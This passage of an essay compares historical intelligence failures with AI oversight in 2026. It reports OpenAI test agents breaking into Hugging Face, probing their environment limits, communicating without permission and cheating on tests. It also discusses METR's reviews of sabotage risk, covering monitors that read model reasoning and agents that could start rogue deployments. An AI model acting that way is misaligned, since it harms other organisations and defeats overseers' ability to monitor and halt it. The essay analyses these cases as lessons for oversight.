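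OpenAI missed another chance when Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face had already attributed the break-in to a system of autonomous AI agents, though it did not know which model they used. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had finished repairing a service that its own agents had compromised, yet it approached Hugging Face only as a possible victim.

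OpenAI concluded that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A chart of ExploitGym scores would have been little help, because the scores record how many problems the agents solve and could have risen smoothly all summer. The warning signs were in the other things the agents did, which staff came across through security alerts and chance observations.

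### What the two failures have in common

People at both Pearl Harbor and OpenAI already had an innocent explanation for the signals they received. The lieutenant in Hawaii was expecting American bombers. OpenAI's on-call staff were dealing with a test in which agents were meant to attack software, so a security alarm was less surprising than it would have been elsewhere. Agents also cheat on tests fairly often, usually through simple shortcuts, which made the important signals harder to pick out. The lieutenant was wrong about whose planes they were, whereas OpenAI's staff correctly identified where the activity came from but wrongly assumed it was safe because they knew its source.

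The July repairs resemble Short's precautions against sabotage. After receiving a war warning, Short guarded against one of the less serious dangers on the Navy secretary's list. OpenAI's responders did more, since they found a real compromise and closed the route they knew about. In both cases, a reasonable response to a narrower threat may have made the people in charge feel they had dealt with the warning.

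Information failed to spread for different reasons in the two cases. Washington deliberately restricted Magic, for a serious reason. Schelling, in the foreword that SKMurphy reprints, compared such intelligence to a string of pearls "too precious to wear". OpenAI's difficulties seem closer to another failure Schelling lists, responsibility defined so poorly that nobody acts, and OpenAI does not blame secrecy in its account. The company has since promised to specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test.

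Parker's complaint about unread naval messages also has a close parallel. After the incident, OpenAI searched records of millions of training and test runs, including the models' written reasoning. For one training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission. OpenAI already had this evidence in its files, and it was much easier to use than the Japanese naval code because the reasoning was mostly in English and other software could search it. An AI developer can also choose to use more computing power to read its logs, whereas a shortage of expert codebreakers is hard to fix within a few months.

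Like the Army and Navy, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. OpenAI had preserved files containing stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. After the companies compared their evidence on July 20, the connection became clear within a day.

OpenAI's failure is harder to excuse than that of the commanders in Hawaii, because OpenAI could have stopped the test. Kimmel and Short could not call off the Japanese attack, and a constant alert would have worn out their crews and aircraft. The signs in May and June were far too vague to identify Hugging Face as the target, but they were specific enough to justify pausing the test, which would have kept the agents from breaking into any target.

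### Hindsight in both cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. One way to limit it is to separate what people noticed at the time from what investigators found later. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board in May, the network activity in June and the compromise in July. The increase in bad behaviour during training belongs with the later discoveries, because OpenAI found it with monitoring tools that it had improved after learning from the incident what to look for. The behaviour may still have been "not that hidden", as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues.

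The number of similar alarms that came to nothing also matters. Suppose that only one in 200 alerts like the one on June 27 precedes a break-in. On-call staff who always let the test continue would then be right 99.5% of the time, and the one exception would look like obvious negligence afterwards. But, as with Grabo's 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, a precaution would still be worthwhile if the loss from taking it were less than a two-hundredth of the damage from a break-in. Pausing a test for a day is a small loss compared with an attack on another company. On these assumptions, the June decision was a mistake even without hindsight, although an understandable one.

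Official inquiries can suffer from the same bias. In a secret part of its report, the Army Pearl Harbor Board wrote that Washington had "a reasonably complete disclosure of the Japanese plans and intentions" before the attack. Parker reviewed the intercepts and found ample evidence that war was imminent, but concluded that the naval intelligence available to officials did not indicate an attack on Pearl Harbor.

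People under investigation may make the opposite error, because they have an interest in showing that nobody could have known. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Army board's main report, describes a "startling" contrast between what responsible officials wrote about the danger of an air attack before December 7 and what they said afterwards. Documents from before the event, such as the Navy secretary's letter, are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

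Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's early warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work. But it asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period begins after the May observation, the June alert and the July repairs. The Pearl Harbor inquiry could question the officers involved and publish a dissenting report. OpenAI may yet face a similar inquiry, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and other states asked it to preserve its internal documents.

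## The assumption that failed in the Yom Kippur War, and its likeness in AI forecasting

Better information sharing would have helped in Hawaii and at OpenAI, but it would have helped Israel much less in 1973. By early October, Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, already had most of the evidence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but its senior officers explained nearly all of it away. A governing assumption, which Israelis call "the Conception", shaped how they interpreted this evidence and everything else they learned.

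### What the Conception held

The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry into the war, described the belief as having two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so keep the Israeli air force out of the fighting. The second was that Syria would not start a major war unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

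Aman watched for long-range Soviet aircraft, and for Scud missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. Because it believed Syria would not attack without Egypt, it expected no attack from Syria either if Egypt lacked these weapons. Aman therefore gave little weight to evidence about Syrian tanks alone, however alarming it looked.

The belief began as a fairly accurate account of Egyptian policy. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, and Egyptian leaders concluded that they could not fight again without a way to counter Israeli air power. Israel knew this from Ashraf Marwan, President Nasser's son-in-law and later an aide to President Sadat. Marwan began working for Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, around 1970 and supplied records of Egypt's requests to Moscow for aircraft and missiles. The belief also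 held up in 1971, which Sadat declared the "year of decision" and then let end without a war.

In October 1972 Sadat changed his mind and told his senior commanders that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had. He dismissed the war minister, who objected. Egypt now planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the far bank, within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles. The missiles would protect the troops from Israeli aircraft, so Egypt no longer needed bombers that could reach Israeli airfields. Reports of the change reached Israel, some of them from Marwan himself, but Aman kept judging the likelihood of war by how many bombers Egypt had.

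### The alert of May 1973

In April 1973 Marwan and other sources warned that Egypt would attack around mid-May. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, and Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, took the warnings seriously, but Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, told the government that war was unlikely. Elazar raised the army's readiness anyway, in an alert called Blue-White, and the army brought forward some purchases and the formation of new units. No attack had come by August, when the army ended the alert.

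The quiet May was only weak evidence that Zeira understood Egypt better than his critics did, though many people drew that conclusion. Someone who forecasts that an unlikely event will not happen is nearly always right, even if their reasoning is poor. Suppose an official in April thought the Conception was equally likely to be still true or out of date, and put the chance of war in May at 2% if it was true and 30% if it was out of date. A month without war should have raised the official's confidence in the Conception only from 50% to 58%.

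Historians disagree about why Egypt did not attack in May. Sadat later claimed he had never meant to. Others think he postponed the attack, which would mean Marwan's warnings were correct when he gave them, as were the warnings about Hitler's repeatedly delayed offensive in the west. Soviet Scuds also reached Egypt during 1973, so part of the Conception's condition for war was being met while the Conception was most trusted.

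### Five signs and five explanations

On September 13 Israeli pilots shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft. Over the next three weeks Israel received several warning signs, and Aman had an explanation for each.

| Date | What Israel learned | How Aman explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September onwards | Syria was massing tanks and artillery near the Golan Heights | Syria feared another Israeli blow, or wanted a limited revenge for its aircraft |
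| September 25 | King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
| From October 1 | Egypt was moving troops and bridging equipment to the canal | Egypt was holding its usual autumn exercise |
| October 4–5 | The Soviet Union was flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria | Moscow had quarrelled with its allies, or feared an Israeli attack |
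| October 5 | New photographs showed Egyptian forces along the canal on an unprecedented scale | The exercise and fear of Israel could account for this too |

Each explanation was plausible on its own, but the comforting conclusion required all of them to be true. If five independent explanations each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33%. Aman's explanations were not fully independent, since one exercise could account for several of the signs on the canal, but the exercise could not easily explain the Soviet evacuation.

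Some people in the system did read the signs correctly. On October 1 Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, wrote that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not forward the paper.

Aman's written assessment of October 5 is the clearest example of the Conception's influence. In it, Aman described the Egyptian preparations in detail and admitted that they looked offensive, but judged an attack improbable because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. Aman had no fresh evidence for this claim. It took the claim from the Conception and used it to discount the evidence against the Conception.

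That night Marwan met Zamir in London and told him the war would begin the next day towards sunset. Israel's leaders had the message before dawn on October 6. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon.

### Shared belief or individual conduct?

The Agranat Commission, chaired by the Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed Aman's leaders for holding stubbornly to the Conception when Egypt's growing strength should have made them re-examine it. It also criticised Zeira for promising the army at least 48 hours' notice of war, because the army had based its plans for calling up reservists on that promise. The commission recommended removing Zeira, three other intelligence officers and Elazar. It did not hold Meir or Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, directly responsible. Many Israelis found this unfair, particularly to Elazar,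 who had ordered the alert in May. Meir resigned within days.

The commission's account suggests a general explanation, that intelligent people fit the evidence to a belief they share. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, argued in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that this understates the responsibility of particular people. Several officers in Aman expected war, as did Zamir. Israel also had special listening devices that could tap Egyptian communications. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira refused to switch them on during the crisis and let his superiors believe they were working. Dayan and Elazar therefore took the lack of intercepts as a sign that nothing was happening.

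Bar-Joseph also argued, with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, that Zeira and his chief analyst for Egypt had an unusually strong "need for cognitive closure", meaning that they wanted firm answers and disliked ambiguity. Zeira rejected the blame and has argued that Marwan was a double agent who deceived Israel.

The listening devices are the best evidence for Bar-Joseph's view, because leaving them off was a decision not to collect evidence rather than a misreading of it. The personality diagnosis is weaker evidence, because researchers made it after the failure and they seldom study confident men who turn out to be right. The shared belief also reached well beyond Zeira's office. American intelligence agencies judged war unlikely until the last hours, partly because they trusted Israeli assessments. The two explanations are compatible, since a man who is certain that there will be no war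 has little reason to risk exposing his most secret devices.

### "The trend will continue at its present slope"

The closest parallel to the Conception in AI forecasting is the belief that progress will continue at about its recent pace. This belief is reasonable and has a good record over short periods, as was once true of the Conception. Forecasters who assumed this pace or a slower one have mostly been surprised by how fast progress was.

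In 2021, when the best AI model scored about 7% on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict future scores. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 13%. The actual result was 50%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also underestimated AI's progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and that AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July of that year.

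Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a much wider set of forecasts in October, including those of a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the panel expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by December, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

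Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd attributes these misses partly to the trend speeding up in 2024. Early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often assumed a pace halfway between the old and new ones. On Epoch's index, where those paces were six and 14 points a year, a halfway forecast would have fallen eight points short after two years, or about seven months of progress at the faster rate. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a test is roughly as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%.

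Forecasters have sometimes overestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey of AI experts and found that the experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's well-known scenario of very fast progress, predicted faster advances than occurred in its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. According to Todd, company leaders were also too optimistic, but only by months. Most forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on employment or economic growth.

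Correcting a forecast can also produce the opposite error. After Opus 4.6 made the January forecast of 24 hours look much too low, Cotra guessed in March that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. By November, models had reached a time horizon of a working week, which suggests that this second guess may be too high.

### The admissions of November 2026

The largest revision followed METR's November 5 assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of the detailed forecasts they had published less than three months earlier gave a speed-up that large by November under a 4% chance.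 Daniel Kokotajlo, the boldest forecaster in the group, had predicted an even chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's report, everyone in the group thought this was likely to happen in 2027.

Others also changed their minds publicly. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by the military news site Defense One, covered experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for gradual progress, warned that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. The warning doesn't contradict his original argument, which allowed for very fast growth once AI did the research, but it does show that expecting gradual progress gives little reason to assume a takeover is far off.

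People who study this question for a living were also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was more surprised by their reaction, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing for months.

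Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people are now revising their forecasts too quickly. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, but not whether AI that excels at such research would soon surpass people at everything else, which is the step sceptics doubt most. They expect progress in other fields to be limited by the need for data from outside AI research, which METR's report does not address. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

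### "Research speeds up dangerously only once AI can replace researchers"

The other belief is that, if the danger is AI that rapidly improves AI, the sign to watch for is a model that can do a researcher's job. There is a reasonable argument for waiting until one can. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code and the other half on work that AI cannot help with. Even instant coding would then only double the researcher's output, and a much larger speed-up would require AI that could also do the rest. Readers of a July 2026 note by METR's Thomas Kwa about coding at Anthropic raised a version of this point.

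Anthropic relied on something close to this belief in a February 2026 risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

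Models had saturated most of Anthropic's own tests of this ability, so the company depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Respondents judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey also labelled the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

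Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had meant a different threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. One never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic still counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five and called the follow-up a minor issue. Still, the follow-up somewhat resembled Aman's habits in 1973, because Anthropic put extra questions only to the people whose answers pointed to danger.

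METR's more important objection was to the belief itself. AI might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then become enormously faster without anyone losing the title of researcher.

An earlier result had seemed to favour the sceptics, as the quiet May of 1973 had. In a trial described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, while believing that it made them faster. This was good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but AI was changing too quickly for it to be a reliable guide to those of 2026. METR drew a more durable lesson, that people judge their own speed-up badly, and used it as another reason to distrust Anthropic's survey.

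### What METR found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or three times.

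The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The scores of released models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the earlier trend with Opus 4.7. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change more likely. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which is a form of Lewis's objection about unequal steps. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which may exaggerate the change.

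METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other factors had probably mattered more a year earlier. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence, which was consistent with the results of its own trial.

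Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a mere doubling would still imply a drastic change in how researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. AI capabilities grow through more training compute and through better software. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software supplies two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.
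2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). Tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

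Each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, the second step overstates the labour required. The agreement with the staff's figure of 12 is encouraging but may be a coincidence. Even so, METR's account mostly describes AI helping people, with early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training. If its central estimate is right, Anthropic's progress doubled while the company still employed and needed its researchers.

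### When Anthropic crossed its own threshold

By then, Anthropic's policy had moved away from the idea of replacement. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

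The August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

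In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra had read METR's assessment and thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

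A threshold based on expectation can provide a warning before the event, as Copple wanted military plans to do, but it also leaves the date to the company's judgment. The central estimate was just below two in August and progress was speeding up, so Anthropic could reasonably have expected to pass two soon. Because its policy uses the word "expect", it could have declared the threshold met three months earlier.

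### How far the likeness goes

A defender of AI forecasters and developers can fairly reply that these beliefs were nothing like the Conception, because people stated them openly and dropped them within months. The AI Futures Project published its probabilities, graded itself, and announced its error five days after METR's report. Anthropic let a critic into its offices. By contrast, Aman never revised its central belief, though nearly a year passed between Sadat's decision and the attack. Aman also had no equal in the Israeli government to challenge its estimates, whereas METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in one year.

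This reply is strong for the second belief, which METR criticised in May. By July, Anthropic's threshold referred to the pace of progress. The reply is less convincing for the first belief. Forecasters revised their numbers after every surprise from MATH onwards, but many then underestimated the pace of the next stretch of progress. Egypt's change of plan was a single event that Aman could have discovered and corrected for. A forecaster who extends a trend has to allow for future changes in slope, and updating to the latest figures does not do this.

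Few Israelis could read Marwan's documents for themselves. Similarly, few people outside Anthropic can check METR's conclusions, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern if acceleration is the danger. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

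A few months is also a long time at the pace METR describes. If the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced it. At twice the earlier rate, the company would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time.

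## Deception and filtered reporting before Barbarossa and in AI oversight

In 1973, Israel's intelligence service formed the mistaken belief and passed it up to the government. In 1941, the mistake began with Stalin, who had made up his mind about what Hitler would do and whose subordinates had good reason not to contradict him. The Germans then supplied a false explanation for the troops that everyone could see.

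### What Moscow could see

Hitler signed the order to prepare Operation Barbarossa on December 18, 1940, while Germany and the Soviet Union still had a non-aggression pact. Over the next six months Germany moved most of its army east, and it could not hide three million men. German reconnaissance planes also kept crossing the border. In April the Soviets sent a note protesting 80 flights in about three weeks. One of the planes had landed near the Ukrainian town of Rovno carrying a camera and a map of the area.

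Soviet agents supplied many of the other warnings. Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German air ministry who spied for Moscow, reported in mid-June that preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had learned from the German ambassador there to expect an attack in the second half of June. The American government passed on a warning in March. In April, Winston Churchill sent Stalin a short message about German tank divisions moving towards southern Poland, without revealing that Britain knew of them from decoded German signals. Even the German ambassador in Moscow, who opposed the war, hinted at the danger over breakfast with a Soviet diplomat in May.

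On the evening of June 21, a German soldier deserted across the border and told his captors that the attack would begin at dawn. Shortly after midnight, Moscow warned its border districts that Germany might attack on June 22 or 23, but told them not to respond to provocations. Many units had not received the order when the German guns opened fire a little after three. The Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft that day, most of them on the ground.

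### How Golikov sorted the reports

Filipp Golikov, a general with little experience in intelligence, took over Soviet military intelligence in July 1940. His service collected a great deal of accurate information, which he sorted into reports from reliable sources and reports from doubtful ones. Warnings that Germany would attack in 1941 tended to go in the second group.

Golikov's report of March 20, 1941, described several possible German plans, including one that closely resembled the real invasion, with three army groups advancing on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it, and he advised his readers to treat talk of an inevitable war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence. Someone who read only these conclusions would have learned the opposite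 of what the evidence suggested.

On May 31, Golikov reported that Germany had 120 to 122 divisions facing the Soviet Union, which was roughly right. But he put another 122 to 126 against Britain, more than twice the true number. The overcount made German forces look evenly split between the two. It may have been an honest error, since Soviet intelligence overestimated the whole German army, but it fit what Stalin already believed.

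Stalin thought Hitler would not start a second war before finishing the one with Britain. He also suspected Britain of trying to drag him into the fighting, so he gave British warnings little weight and could even see them as proof of a plot. When the head of state security forwarded Schulze-Boysen's report in June, Stalin wrote an obscene dismissal on it and called the source a "disinformer."

Officials knew that disagreeing with Stalin was dangerous. His secret police had shot several earlier heads of military intelligence during the purges of the late 1930s. They arrested Golikov's immediate predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, days after the invasion and shot him in October. Other services also slanted their reports. In May the navy's commander, Nikolai Kuznetsov, sent Stalin a warning from the naval attaché in Berlin and added that he thought it was false and meant to test the Soviet reaction.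 Yet on the night before the invasion, Kuznetsov put his fleets on full alert.

Forecasting peace was safer for an official because, if he was wrong, he would share the mistake with Stalin rather than be alone in it. This gave officials a reason to understate the risk of war, and small understatements add up. If an agent thinks an attack is 80% likely and each of three superiors cuts the figure by a quarter before passing it on, the leader reads 34%, although nobody has told an outright lie.

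### The ultimatum that never came

In *Codeword Barbarossa*, Barton Whaley (1973), a scholar of deception, counted more than 80 warnings of the German invasion and asked why they had failed. He was not satisfied with Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation for Pearl Harbor, that noise hides the signals. He argued that Germany had given the Soviet leadership a clear but false account of its troop buildup. In this account, Hitler wanted more grain, oil or territory and would issue an ultimatum before using force.

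The Germans at first used a different cover story. In February 1941 the high command ordered its staff to present the build-up as a gigantic feint to distract Britain from a coming invasion. This became harder to believe as the number of divisions grew. The rumour that Germany would issue an ultimatum explained the divisions much better, because a threat works only if the other side can see it. A Latvian journalist in Berlin, whom Soviet intelligence trusted, was working for the Germans and fed Moscow reassuring material. Some of Moscow's genuine sources also passed on the ultimatum rumour because people around them believed it.

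The story that Germany was massing troops to bargain damaged Soviet judgment by making the build-up seem weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose an official expects a build-up of this size before 95% of attacks but only 10% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, seeing one multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.5. If the official comes to believe that a bargaining Germany would mass the same troops 90% of the time, seeing them multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

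The silence from Berlin then became reassuring. Suppose an official put the chance of an attack within days at 50%, and believed that an ultimatum would already have arrived in 95% of cases if an attack were that close, but in only 5% of cases if it were not. With no ultimatum, the official's estimate of the chance of an attack would fall to 5%. But Hitler planned no ultimatum, so its absence was not evidence of safety. On June 14 the Soviet press published a statement denying rumours of war, apparently to draw out a German reply, but Germany did not respond.

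Deception can also work by adding confusion. A commander who plants ten different dates for an attack leaves the enemy unsure which is right. In the early 1980s, Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig distinguished this kind of deception, which increases ambiguity, from the misleading kind, which reduces it. Whaley thought the aim of deception was to make an enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". An official who knows the picture is confused may ask for more information or put troops on alert as a precaution, but one who believes the ultimatum story has no reason to do either.

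### How far was Stalin deceived?

Whaley attributed much of the surprise to the Germans. David Murphy (2005), a former CIA officer, blamed Stalin in *What Stalin Knew*, arguing that Soviet intelligence had supplied what he needed, but that he had rejected it and terrorised the people who could have corrected him. Gabriel Gorodetsky (1999), in *Grand Delusion*, took Stalin's reasoning more seriously. He argued that Stalin was trying to stay out of a war his army was not ready for, feared a separate peace between Britain and Germany, and deluded himself that diplomacy could still buy time. The Soviet defector who wrote as Viktor Suvorov made the more radical claim that Stalin was preparing to attack first, which most specialists, including Gorodetsky, reject.

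Stalin's note on Schulze-Boysen's report supports Murphy's view. If false evidence had merely misled Stalin, he should have welcomed a source inside the German air ministry. But in the spring he called up about 800,000 reservists under the cover of training and began moving armies west from the interior. This suggests that he thought war was possible but expected some warning before it came.

Stalin could not punish British analysts, and they could read some of Germany's secret signals. Yet for much of the spring they too thought that Hitler wanted concessions and would issue an ultimatum before attacking. The ultimatum theory could therefore convince people who had no reason to flatter Stalin. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded only on June 12, ten days before the invasion, that Hitler had decided to attack. By then the evidence against the theory was strong, and British analysts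 dropped it, but it persisted in Moscow until the invasion began. Stalin's hold over his subordinates explains that persistence better than deception does, though deception explains why the mistake was so widespread.

### What companies tell their overseers

AI overseers learn much of what they know from the companies they oversee, though they face nothing like Stalin's police. A developer decides which tests to run on an unreleased model and writes the report on the model's risks. METR did the most detailed outside checks on such reports in 2025 and 2026.

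METR began its first review of this kind in August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low. It had read the unredacted report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and had asked the company follow-up questions in writing and in calls.

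METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. In one of its first answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model trained to avoid certain statements may stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

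The wrong answer seems to have come from miscommunication inside Anthropic, with no intent to mislead. It still resembles one of the ways information degraded in Moscow, because what some people knew about the training had not reached those who wrote the assurance. METR tried to guard against this by interviewing staff who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could also approach other employees privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

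A second review, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the conclusion but found more weaknesses in the argument. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers affected how far the evidence could be trusted. For instance, Anthropic disclosed privately that its tests of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. This left METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

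The third exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's full written reasoning, and information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

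### Who chose what the public could read

The companies' formal control over METR's conclusions loosened during this period, but they kept control over the evidence.

| Review | The company's power over what METR published |
|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information and changed nothing |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic could veto the whole review; METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
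| May 2026, four companies | No company could veto the report, but each approved the use of its non-public information and could withdraw unannounced |
| November 2026, AI research at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

In the two sabotage reviews, METR read the passages that Anthropic removed and could judge the reasons for removing them. Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the public lost little, although it would have labelled the safety redaction differently and believed that Anthropic could safely have released some of the information in one passage. By contrast, nobody outside Golikov's service could check his labels against the original reports.

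The redactions in November's assessment of Anthropic's research mattered much more. METR found some of the missing items hard to describe without revealing them, but it could publish a table showing which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike Stalin's generals, readers of that table know roughly where the gaps are.

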